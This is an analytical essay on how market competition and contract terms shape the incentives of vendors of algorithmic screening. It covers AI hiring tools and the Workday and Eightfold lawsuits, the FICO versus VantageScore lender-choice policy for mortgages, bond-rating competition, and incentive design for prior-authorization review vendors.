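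Real tools never err entirely independently, because any of them may reject an odd or badly written résumé. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the excess in shared failures by dividing the actual rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if errors were independent. For two employers that share the tool in the example, this is 0.30 divided by 0.09, or about 3.3. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing an underlying AI model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model.

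Employers may also lose when they all use the same algorithm, even if they choose it for accuracy itself. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two employers that hire in turn from the same applicants. Each can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. Under some conditions, each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet when both use it, they hire worse applicants overall than if both had used their recruiters. Separate recruiters make different mistakes, so one can hire a good applicant whom the other missed. With the shared algorithm, the second employer takes the next applicant on the same ranking, which contains the same mistakes.

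Buying from different vendors may not make employers' hiring errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Errors were also correlated in a résumé-screening task. If employers all buy the most accurate model they can find, their mistakes may become more alike.

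Workday argues that its own product is less uniform than this because two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them. A person might get a strong match at one employer and a weak match at another. The shared-tool row in the example is an extreme case, and nobody outside the vendors has the data to tell how close the market is to it.

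### Human recruiters as the alternative

Human recruiters discriminate too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost responses. Such discrimination does serious harm, but applicants can partly escape it by applying to other companies. If many companies shared a hiring tool with the same average bias, applicants could have fewer alternatives.

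AI can also open jobs to people whom recruiters would have missed. The best evidence comes from *Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025) with about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work, and 17 percent more people still in the job after a month. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 percent chose the AI.

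Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions in this experiment, based on the interviews and a test. The results therefore support using AI to give more people a good interview, but not to decide who gets an interview. They also show that an employer can evaluate a hiring tool on more than speed and cost, although even this experiment followed only the people who were hired.

### Workday in court

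Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he sent more than 100 applications to employers using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 3,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time by luck. But chances vary widely between people and jobs, so Mobley's record alone can't show that the software was responsible.

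The first dispute was whether applicants can sue a vendor that isn't the employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024, then let an amended version go ahead that July. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that Lin accepted that employers may have delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", which would make Workday their agent. Epstein Becker Green reports that at an earlier hearing the court asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected every applicant from historically Black colleges.

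Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, since they don't require intent. In June 2026 she also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, which is also how tool F causes harm. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only job qualifications.

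In May 2025, the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over bring their age claims together, even though they had applied to different employers that may have used the features differently (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined the case. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants, which Workday says would include millions. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

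After nearly four years of litigation, there is still no public count of wrongly rejected applicants. In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data as privileged because its lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belongs to the employers. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it.

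Workday also points out that applicants reported the same rejection or silence whether or not an employer had switched on the disputed features. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the reports come from people who joined a lawsuit over being turned down. Their reports can't show whether rejection was more common where the features were on.

### The Eightfold suit and what liability would change

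Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 to make its scoring of job applicants visible, after applying for jobs through its platform without getting an interview. National Law Review lists Microsoft, PayPal and Starbucks among Eightfold's customers. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered social media profiles, location data and internet activity that applicants had not submitted, and scored each person from zero to five. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labelled some applicants a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human read their applications.

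The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law covering files that companies use to judge people for credit or work. Applicants would then have rights to notice and to dispute errors. Eightfold replied in its April motion to dismiss that it only supplies software that analyses information for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it was still seeking dismissal and denied compiling dossiers from outside sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The federal consumer bureau published guidance in 2024 that favoured applying the law to such uses, but withdrew it in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

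If the plaintiffs win, more applicants would learn that a score exists and could correct errors in their data, such as a wrong employer or date. That would not help someone whose data is accurate but whose score is a bad prediction.

A win against Workday would change the vendor's costs more directly. Rejecting good applicants currently costs a vendor little as long as recruiters are happy. If vendors had to pay for discriminatory rejections, they would have reason to test their tools more carefully, and a risky tool might become more expensive, so that even an employer comparing only prices would take some of the harm into account. But this pressure would apply only to discrimination, not to errors that affect every group equally.

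Liability could also make vendors harder to compare. If running bias tests through lawyers keeps the results privileged, vendors have a reason to do so and to withhold the results from customers, because sharing them could forfeit the privilege. Employers may need those results more than before, since Holland & Hart notes that vendors may count as employers' agents under California's rules, which makes it more important to check a vendor before buying.

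Vendors could respond by leaving more decisions to their customers. The court has said that Workday can be liable as an agent for what its own AI does, but not for screening on criteria that an employer chose. The maker of tool F could turn its gap rule into an optional setting and advertise the lower interview costs. An employer that switched the setting on would reject the same 60 good applicants and would probably be solely liable.

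## Credit scores: lenders, investors and the choice of score

A lender finds out that its credit scores work badly when borrowers stop paying, whereas an employer may never find out the same about its screening tool. A lender that keeps its loans loses money on every default, so it has good reason to drop a vendor whose scores predict defaults poorly. But many lenders sell their loans soon after making them, and someone else then takes the loss. Competition can therefore favour accurate scores among lenders that keep their loans and generous scores among those that sell them.

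A credit score is a number, usually between 300 and 850, that ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, typically by 90 days or more. Score companies calculate it from records of past borrowing, which three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect and sell. FICO, a separate company, designed the scores that most US lenders have long used. FICO's main competitor, VantageScore, belongs to the three bureaus, as Baynes (2026) notes in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*. In this market, the lender is the client and the score company is the vendor.

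### Who pays for a default

Suppose a lender that keeps its loans earns $2,000 on each one that the borrower repays and loses $20,000 on each default. If p is the chance of default, a loan is worth making when

(1 − p) × $2,000 > p × $20,000

or when p is below about 9 percent. A bad estimate of p is expensive. If a worse score added one percentage point to the default rate on 10,000 loans, it would cost the lender $2.2 million. Scores at $10 each, a price FICO now offers some mortgage lenders, would cost $100,000 for the same loans, so even a free score would be a bad bargain if it predicted that much worse.

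These losses take time to appear, and they depend on the economy as well as the score. Among US mortgages made in 2018, 6.0 percent eventually fell 90 days behind, compared with 1.6 percent of those made in 2021. A lender that tried a new score in 2021 could easily have credited the vendor for low losses that were due to a good year.

Mortgage lenders often sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that bundle the loans into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. They charge an upfront fee that generally falls as the borrower's credit score rises. A higher score therefore lets the lender offer a cheaper loan and win the customer, while Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bears most of the risk. The two companies can make a lender buy back a loan that broke their rules, but those rules allow the lender to pick the higher of two permitted scores.

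### Two equally accurate scores

Suppose 10,000 people borrow. Half are safe, with a 2 percent chance of default, and half are risky, with a 10 percent chance. Scores X and Y both sort borrowers into a high band and a low band. Each score puts 80 percent of each group in the right band, but their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Same score for everyone | Higher of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safe borrowers in the high band | 4,000 | 4,800 |
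| Risky borrowers in the high band | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Default rate in the high band | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Default rate in the low band | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Total defaults | 600 | 600 |

When lenders always submit the higher score, 1,600 borrowers move from the low band to the high band. Their default rate is 6 percent, which is higher than that of the borrowers already in the high band and lower than that of those who stay in the low band. The default rate therefore rises in both bands, although the borrowers and the total number of defaults stay the same.

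If each default costs the guarantor $20,000, it can cover its losses under a single score by charging $720 in the high band and $1,680 in the low band. Once lenders submit the higher of two scores, those fees fall 13 percent short of its losses. To close the gap, the guarantor would need to charge about $836 and $1,906. The gains would go to borrowers whom the two scores rate differently. A borrower whom both scores rate highly would pay $116 more, and one whom both rate poorly would pay $226 more.

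A lender that refuses to shop between scores will lose some of those borrowers to one that shops. Vendors are also under pressure to make their formulas more generous. If Y's vendor did so and the guarantor kept the same bands, Y would be the higher score more often and would sell better.

### FICO against VantageScore

For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only one credit score model, Classic FICO. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved two newer ones in 2022, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), lenders would have had to deliver both new scores with every loan, so they would have had no choice of score. In July 2025 the agency announced an interim policy, called lender choice, which lets lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan.

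A trial with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and in September the agency opened VantageScore to all approved lenders. At first lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Since October 1, both scores have used the same fee table, as Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, which would have counted as 688 under the old rule.

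VantageScore's share of the mortgages that went into securities rose from 5 percent in September to more than 20 percent in October, according to company figures in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. The timing fits the end of the 20-point deduction, but lenders that had gained access in September were also starting to deliver loans.

A rising share doesn't prove that lenders are shopping for the higher score. Rocket Mortgage, for example, has made VantageScore its preferred model for eligible loans it sells directly to consumers, and a lender that used one model for every loan would not be picking the higher score. A test for shopping would measure how often lenders check both scores and submit the one better for the borrower. National Mortgage Professional's *Credit-Score Choice Is Becoming Part Of The Mortgage Sales Pitch* suggests that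 loan officers who can explain the choice may win customers more easily.

The best estimate of what shopping could do comes from Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, a paper from the actuarial firm Milliman. They took 45 million mortgages from 2013 to 2023 for which both scores were available, and sorted them by Classic FICO, by VantageScore and by whichever was higher. The table gives the share of loans in some of the bands that fell 90 days behind:

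| Score band | Classic FICO | VantageScore | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640–659 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 680–699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 720–739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 780–850 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| All loans | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Default rates within a score band were roughly 30 percent higher than with Classic FICO, while the overall rate stayed the same, as in the example with X and Y. The average score was 755 for Classic FICO, 765 for VantageScore and 775 for the higher of the two. The two scores must have differed by about 30 points on average, because the higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them.

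When the two scores disagreed, the actual default rate tended to fall between the rates for the two score bands. Borrowers with a FICO score of 640 to 659 and a VantageScore of 680 to 699 defaulted 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for their FICO band and 7.1 percent for their VantageScore band. A guarantor that saw both scores could charge for this risk more accurately than with either one alone.

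The 30 percent figure is close to a worst case, because Glowacki and colleagues assume that every lender has both scores and always submits the higher. One industry speaker quoted in JBizNews' *Lenders wrestle with the nuances of modern credit score pricing* said defaults in a band could rise that much "if gaming runs completely amok", but that nobody yet knew how much gaming would occur. The data also start after the 2008 housing crash, so they can't show what score shopping would do in a severe downturn.

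### The replies on price and access

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. FICO, which was about to lose a monopoly, called it "grossly irresponsible" to encourage lenders that "retain no risk" to choose a less predictive score, in its *Statement on FHFA’s Interim Lender Choice Policy, announced Tuesday July 15th*. VantageScore, which stood to gain from the policy, replied in *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026) that a different number from a different model does not make a borrower more likely to default.

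VantageScore is right about each borrower and the total number of defaults among a given set of loans. But guarantors set fees by band, and the risk within a band can rise when lenders choose the score. VantageScore also recommends matching the two scales by observed default rates, so that each band carries the same risk under either model. Glowacki and colleagues repeated their analysis with default-equivalent bands VantageScore had proposed, and the bias remained. Matching the scales corrects for one score being higher on average, but a lender can still pick whichever score errs in the borrower's favour.

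The sponsorship of the research is also in dispute. Milliman's 2025 paper names no sponsor. VantageScore's *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026) says FICO commissioned a later Milliman study comparing VantageScore with FICO 10T. FICO presents Milliman's findings as independent research. Equifax, which part-owns VantageScore and sells credit reports, also warns about "score shopping" in *Tri-Merge Credit Reports in Mortgage*, but as part of an argument against letting lenders buy fewer than three credit reports.

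The case for competition on price is fairly strong. Bill Pulte, the head of the housing regulator, says FICO has raised its price per score 1,800 percent since 2020, while VantageScore puts the increase at more than 1,000 percent in recent years. A cheaper score saves money without making anyone's risk harder to judge. The larger savings that lenders advertise come mostly from lower upfront fees. Rocket says borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing. If the guarantors later raise fees to cover their losses, other borrowers will pay for part of those savings. FICO argues that less accurate predictions cost more than the score itself, which is true for whoever bears the defaults.

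VantageScore also says its model identifies millions of creditworthy people whom older scores miss. It can use rent payments, when the bureaus have them, and changes in a borrower's balances over time. This could help people with short credit histories, but a loan originator quoted in Once (2026), *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, says people with long histories may score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO.

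Classic FICO is due to retire in September 2028, when FICO 10T becomes widely available, though the dates may change. Lenders would still be able to choose between VantageScore and FICO 10T, and FICO says the two could put nearly half of all borrowers in different fee bands.

Some buyers of loans are already protecting themselves. Pennymac, which buys mortgages from smaller lenders, also requires a Classic FICO score when the lender uses VantageScore. Private securities made from mortgages with the new scores have typically included Classic FICO too, according to Sinnock (2026), *S&P prepping for new scores' move to private-label RMBS*. Fitch, which rates these securities, said it could rate pools in which alternative scores accounted for 10 percent or less (Furlan Nunes (2026), *As new credit score models hit RMBS, investors want performance data*).

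This evidence shows sorting at most. VantageScore 4.0 was approved in 2022, well before the lender-choice policy, so its higher average score can't be a response to that policy. An opinion article in National Mortgage News warns that score companies may lower their criteria to win business. That would be pool shift, but the warning is only a prediction. Any later change would have to come through new models, which the regulator must also approve.

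### Bond issuers and the agencies they pay

More evidence of pool shift comes from the agencies that rate company bonds. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. Investors use the rating for free and want it to be accurate.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated bond ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch's share increased, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and explained less of the difference in bond yields.

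S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

The change took place within the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P. They rated more than 99.95 percent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers were not replacing one of them with a more generous agency. Company accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so the change is unlikely to reflect defaults being harder to predict there. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to demand for debt. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would have protected.

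Later studies disagree about whether competition inflates ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and found no link with inflated ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. But a study of companies around the world found that global agencies inflated their ratings after losing market power, according to HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where two of the study's authors work.

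Consumer scores differ from bond ratings in ways that should limit this problem. A rating agency can use its judgement to please one large issuer, whereas a score company applies the same formula to millions of people. Scores are also easier to test, because bond defaults are rare and outsiders can use mortgage data to check a score against tens of millions of loans. And the person being scored doesn't hire the score company. A lender that will sell the loan is more like a bond issuer, or a New York driver choosing a smog test, because it benefits from a favourable result and leaves the risk to others.

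### Borrowers who never get the loan

Default losses put pressure on vendors to avoid approving people who default. Vendors face much less pressure to avoid refusing applicants who would have repaid, because the lender never sees the interest it would have earned from them.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 900 would repay. With the same $2,000 gain and $20,000 loss as before, two scores could produce these results:

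| | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers who repay | 780 | 591 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 20 | 9 |
| Default rate | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Lender's profit | $1,160,000 | $1,002,000 |

A lender that ranks vendors by default rate will choose the strict score. Compared with using the lenient score, the lender gives up $158,000 and turns away 189 more people who would have repaid. Testing the lenient score on past loans won't fully reveal the mistake if the strict score already decided who got those loans.

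The lender could learn more by lending to some people it would normally refuse. If it made 100 such loans and 12 defaulted, it would lose $64,000. Glowacki and colleagues say banks run such tests from time to time, but that past mortgage data can't be used this way because it leaves out the borrowers Classic FICO excluded. So neither VantageScore nor FICO can yet prove whether the people VantageScore would newly admit are good risks.

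A lender that sells its loans has less reason to be strict. It earns money from making a loan, so it will want to approve anyone whose loan the buyer will accept. This may benefit borrowers, unless a higher score gets them a mortgage they can't afford.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders using two equally accurate scores can refuse different people, so a lender may be able to reduce racial or other disparities without losing accuracy. A less discriminatory alternative is a model that meets the lender's needs about as well as the current one but would lead to fewer refusals of people from a disadvantaged group. To find one, a developer trains many versions with different variables, settings or penalties for unequal results, then compares their predictions and approval rates. US lenders are generally not allowed to collect data on race for loans other than mortgages, so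 developers often have to estimate it from names and addresses.

Suppose 8,000 applicants belong to group 1 and 2,000 to group 2, and the gain and loss per loan stay the same:

| Model | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Default rate | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 42% | 3.0% | $7.56 million |
| Alternative 1 | 60% | 50% | 3.0% | $7.77 million |
| Alternative 2 | 60% | 56% | 3.6% | $7.15 million |

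A lender that knew about Alternative 1 would want it even without a law, because it adds 160 loans at the same default rate. Alternative 2 approves still more people from group 2 but costs the lender about $400,000 compared with the current model. Whether Alternative 2 does the job "about as well" is both a legal and a statistical question. The default rates for both alternatives are predictions, because they include people the current model refuses.

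Under the usual test for disparate impact, the plaintiff first shows that a lender's policy harms one group more than others. If the lender then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. Regulators long applied this test under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit. In January 2025, examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described using open-source software to look for alternatives to lenders' models. That November, under new leadership, the bureau proposed a rule that would end disparate-impact claims under the act.

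The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. An agency can't overrule that decision by changing its regulations. Some states also allow such claims under their own laws. A mortgage lender therefore has a firmer legal reason to look for an alternative than a credit card company, whose federal duty depends on what happens to the bureau's rule.

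Lenders that keep their loans and have money to lend have the strongest commercial reason to search for an alternative model, since each good borrower they find is worth $2,000 in the example. But they have to pay for the search before they know whether it will find anything. If it finds an alternative and the lender keeps the old model, the results could become evidence against the lender. A vendor whose clients compare only default rates has little reason to offer the search unprompted, because Alternative 1 would look no better to those clients than the current model.

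A mortgage lender that sells to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would gain even less by commissioning a fairer credit score, because the two companies accept only scores their regulator has approved.

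## Contract terms that change what vendors are rewarded for

An insurer could write a goal of fewer wrongful denials into its contract with a vendor, but it can only pay for what it can measure, and savings are far easier to measure than whether each denial was right. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that strong incentives for a measured task draw effort away from an unmeasured one, and that the best contract may contain no bonus.

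### Why a savings bonus can weaken careful review

One of their examples is a school that pays teachers based on students' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but critics fear they will spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

For a screening vendor, let m be the hours it spends on finding savings and u the hours it spends making sure that patients who need a treatment get it. The client can infer m from the savings figure but can't observe u, so it can only offer

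pay = F + b × m

where F is a fixed fee and b is the bonus. An extra hour on savings brings in b dollars. An extra hour on careful review brings in nothing and is just as much work. If b is positive, the vendor does best by spending all its time on savings. If b is zero, it gains nothing by neglecting either task and will divide its time as the client asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is then the best contract if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk.

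Often the two tasks compete only in part. Leaving out the cost of risk, the best bonus is then

b = vₘ − k × vᵤ

where vₘ and vᵤ are what one more hour of each task is worth to the client, and k is the number of hours of careful review that each extra hour on savings displaces. Suppose an hour on savings is worth $200 and displaces half an hour of review. If review is worth $300 an hour, the best bonus is $50. If it is worth $400 an hour, the best bonus is zero.

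The formula can also support a larger bonus when k is negative. This may happen when a doctor reads the whole file, because the same hour of reading can both reveal waste and protect needed care. The case for flat fees is therefore strongest where a vendor can save money without careful reading, for example by sending more requests to hurried reviewers.

### What a flat fee gives up

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, but that a bonus can get them to do more. A vendor on a flat fee may therefore let more waste through. Suppose a vendor paid a share of savings would catch 80 of 100 unwarranted requests and wrongly refuse 70 patients, while the same vendor on a flat fee would catch 60 and wrongly refuse 20. At $1,000 per treatment, the client on the flat fee pays for an extra $20,000 of useless care, some of which may be risky, but after appeals 45 more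 patients get a treatment they were entitled to. The flat fee is the better choice if each of those 45 treatments is worth at least $450 more than it costs. If the flat fee helped only nine patients, each treatment would have to be worth over $2,200 more than it costs.

A client could try to keep some of the bonus by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the rest. An insurer could pay one company a share of the money it recovers from fraudulent bills and pay another a flat fee to judge medical need. It could also have its own salaried staff review requests. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. But in-house review can be just as harsh, as with Cigna's PxDx system,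 which the company built itself.

The greater weakness of a flat fee is that it doesn't change how buyers choose vendors. Suppose renewal would bring a vendor $50,000 in profit, and wrongly refusing 50 more patients would improve its savings figure enough to raise its chance of renewal from 50 to 75 percent. Those refusals are then worth $12,500 to the vendor, or $250 each, even though its fee hasn't changed. A higher flat fee would increase that reward, much as higher fees gave arbitrators more reason to please brokerage firms.

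### Putting a price on wrongful denials

A client could instead keep the savings share and charge the vendor for wrongful refusals. With a 15 percent share, vendor A earns $14,700 on 1,000 requests, and B earns $21,450 by wrongly refusing 50 more patients. B earns $6,750 more, or $135 for each additional wrongful refusal. An expected penalty of $135 per wrongful refusal would eliminate that advantage. If doctors check only 5 percent of cases, the penalty has to be 20 times as large, or $2,700 for each wrongful refusal they find.

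| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 20 | 70 |
| 15 percent share of savings | $14,700 | $21,450 |
| Expected penalties | $2,700 | $9,450 |
| Vendor's income | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| What the client keeps, including penalties | $86,000 | $131,000 |

B no longer earns more than A, but the client is still $45,000 better off with B. The penalty makes B more attractive to the client because the client collects the money, as with the quality cut in Medicare's WISeR pilot. The client will prefer A only if each wrongful denial costs it at least $900 on average, or $18,000 for each error found. If the penalties went to patients instead, that threshold would fall to $765.

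The right penalty also depends on the treatment. If s is the vendor's share, c the cost of the treatment, r the chance that an appeal reverses a wrongful denial and p the chance that a check finds it, the penalty per error found must be at least

s × (1 − r) × c ÷ p

This comes to about $46,000 for a $17,200 nerve stimulator, with the same share and chances. A fixed penalty of $2,700 would hardly deter a vendor from refusing stimulators.

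Even the $135 expected penalty removes the profit only from refusals the vendor knows are wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a $1,000 request is for unneeded treatment. The vendor will still refuse it, because it earns $150 if the treatment was unneeded and breaks even if the patient needed it. The expected penalty would have to be $285, or $5,700 per error found, to remove the profit from such refusals. If the penalty were much higher, the vendor would approve anything doubtful, including wasteful treatment.

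A vendor can also reduce its penalties without making better decisions. It can dispute what counts as a wrongful denial, or keep asking for documents until the doctor withdraws the request, which leaves no denial to check.

Holding back payment until appeals close is simpler, because the client doesn't need to hire anyone to find errors. It stops a vendor from keeping its share of savings that an appeal later cancels. But in the example, A's $14,700 and B's $21,450 already leave out the reversed denials, so B would wait longer for its money and still earn more. The client would have to charge an extra $1,350 for every reversal to close the gap. B could then avoid the charge by denying patients who seldom appeal.

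### Controlling the threshold

Some terms restrict what the vendor may do instead of changing what it earns. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess. For example, a contract could require the client's written approval for every change to the review threshold, which EviCore sometimes adjusted without its clients' knowledge.

This would end secret changes, but a vendor could get the same result by retraining its model. If the new model scored every request 20 points lower, a 75 percent threshold would send the same requests to review as a 95 percent threshold did before. The contract should also cover new versions of the model and limit the share of requests that go to review. Even then, a client that wants more denials can approve the change. The insurers that reportedly asked EviCore for "high touch" plans presumably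 would.

Rules about medical criteria don't solve this problem, because a vendor can raise its review threshold without changing its guidelines. Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme, for example, requires its insurers to submit their clinical guidelines for approval and publish them (Smithey and Melo, *Striking a Balance in Utilization Management*, 2026). MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, reports in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) that federal guidance for Medicare Advantage bars insurers from using AI to shift coverage criteria over time.

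The threshold may also influence the reviewers. Smithey and Melo report a concern that reviewers who know a model declined to approve a request may look for reasons to refuse it. A contract could require the vendor to hide the scores from reviewers and mix in some requests the model would have approved. The vendor would have to pay for the extra reviews and would probably pass on the cost.

### Logs and the right to test

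A decision log would record each request's score, the threshold and model version at the time, how long the reviewer spent on it, the reason for the decision and the result of any appeal. A client could use the log to see whether a vendor became stricter before a renewal, or whether its doctors were signing denials in seconds. State Medicaid agencies often lack this information about the insurers they hire. They told MACPAC that they might notice automation only if it changed overall figures such as denial rates.

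Logs have limits too. A vendor can fill the reason field with stock phrases, and the log will not include treatments that doctors have stopped requesting. The log is also useful only if someone at the client reads it.

The right to test the model goes further, because the client can submit cases whose correct answers it already knows. Testing can reveal errors that affect many people. A patient advocate told MACPAC about a coding error in one state's algorithm that had led to denials for large numbers of people. Advocates also said that insurers and review companies often cited intellectual property to keep them from examining such tools. A vendor that allows testing could supply a special version for the test or change the model afterwards, so the contract would have to give the client access to the version in use, and access again after updates.

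Many buyers never secure such terms. *Fairness Theatre* describes contracts that typically forbid the buyer to inspect or change a model's design. Even when a contract grants audit rights, technical complexity and poor vendor cooperation often make them useless.

The study also tested how much a buyer can do without access to the inner workings of a vendor's model. It used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario that relies on software to identify new students at risk of not finishing their programmes. The researchers built a stand-in for the vendor's model and tried six ways of adjusting only its results to make them fairer. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. As set up in the study, two of the methods favoured groups that were already better off because they used a group's size as a sign of disadvantage.

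The title refers to cases in which the fairness figures on a college's dashboard improve while students face the same errors or worse ones. The study was a simulation at one college, and its exact error rates may not apply to any real vendor's product. But an insurer that can only adjust a vendor's final scores is in much the same position as the college. It can change who gets refused, but it can't correct the reason the model misjudges them.

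### Indemnities

With an indemnity, the vendor promises to cover the client's losses if someone sues. This should make the vendor more careful, because it would pay for its errors, but it could make the client less careful. An insurer with a full indemnity could hire B, keep the extra savings and leave B to pay any damages. Patients would gain little if B went bankrupt or few of them sued.

US courts often refuse to enforce full indemnities for discrimination, according to PLUS's *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), an article two lawyers wrote for an association of liability insurance professionals. In one case, a property developer tried to recover all its losses from an architect whose designs allegedly broke disability law. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that "denying indemnification encourages the reasonable care required" by the law. Some courts let a company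 recover the part of the loss that its contractor caused. They may also let it sue over a separate promise, such as a duty to report defects.

So a client has a better chance of enforcing specific duties than a general promise to cover everything. The lawyers advise insurers to require regular testing, audit rights and openness about training data, but their advice concerns discrimination. Courts may treat indemnities for ordinary wrongful denials differently.

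### Leaving denials out of the renewal decision

The terms discussed so far mostly affect a vendor after it has won the contract. A client could reduce selection by committing to ignore denial rates and savings when it compares bids or decides on renewal. B's extra refusals would then give it no advantage.

The client still needs a way to choose a vendor without rewarding one for approving everything. It could have doctors judge a sample of both approvals and denials. In the example, A is right about 96 percent of requests and B about 91 percent. A vendor that approved every request would be right about 90 percent, because only 100 of the 1,000 requests are unwarranted. An overall accuracy score therefore ranks A first but barely distinguishes B from no review at all. The client would learn more by scoring wrongful denials and missed waste separately.

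A client may find it hard to ignore savings. Its finance staff will see total spending even if the bid form omits it, and vendors' salespeople can mention their denial rates in conversation. The client could have a separate team score the bids without seeing those figures, but its executives could still overrule the team or find A's performance "unsatisfactory" for some other reason.

### Two federal rules against rewarding denials

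US law already bans some rewards for denying care. Most states pay private insurers to run Medicaid plans. *Coverage and authorization of services*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, requires the contracts for these plans to prohibit paying reviewers in a way that gives them an incentive to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary services. The ban covers "individuals or entities that conduct utilization management activities", which includes outside vendors.

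A savings-share contract seems to conflict with this rule, because the vendor earns more from every refusal that stands, even when the care was necessary. A plan might reply that its fee rewards only the removal of unnecessary care. The rule doesn't mention savings shares, so the answer would depend on how the contract works in practice. A flat fee with renewal based on savings would be even harder to challenge, because the rule covers compensation but not how a plan chooses its vendors. The rule also doesn't apply to traditional Medicare, where WISeR operates.

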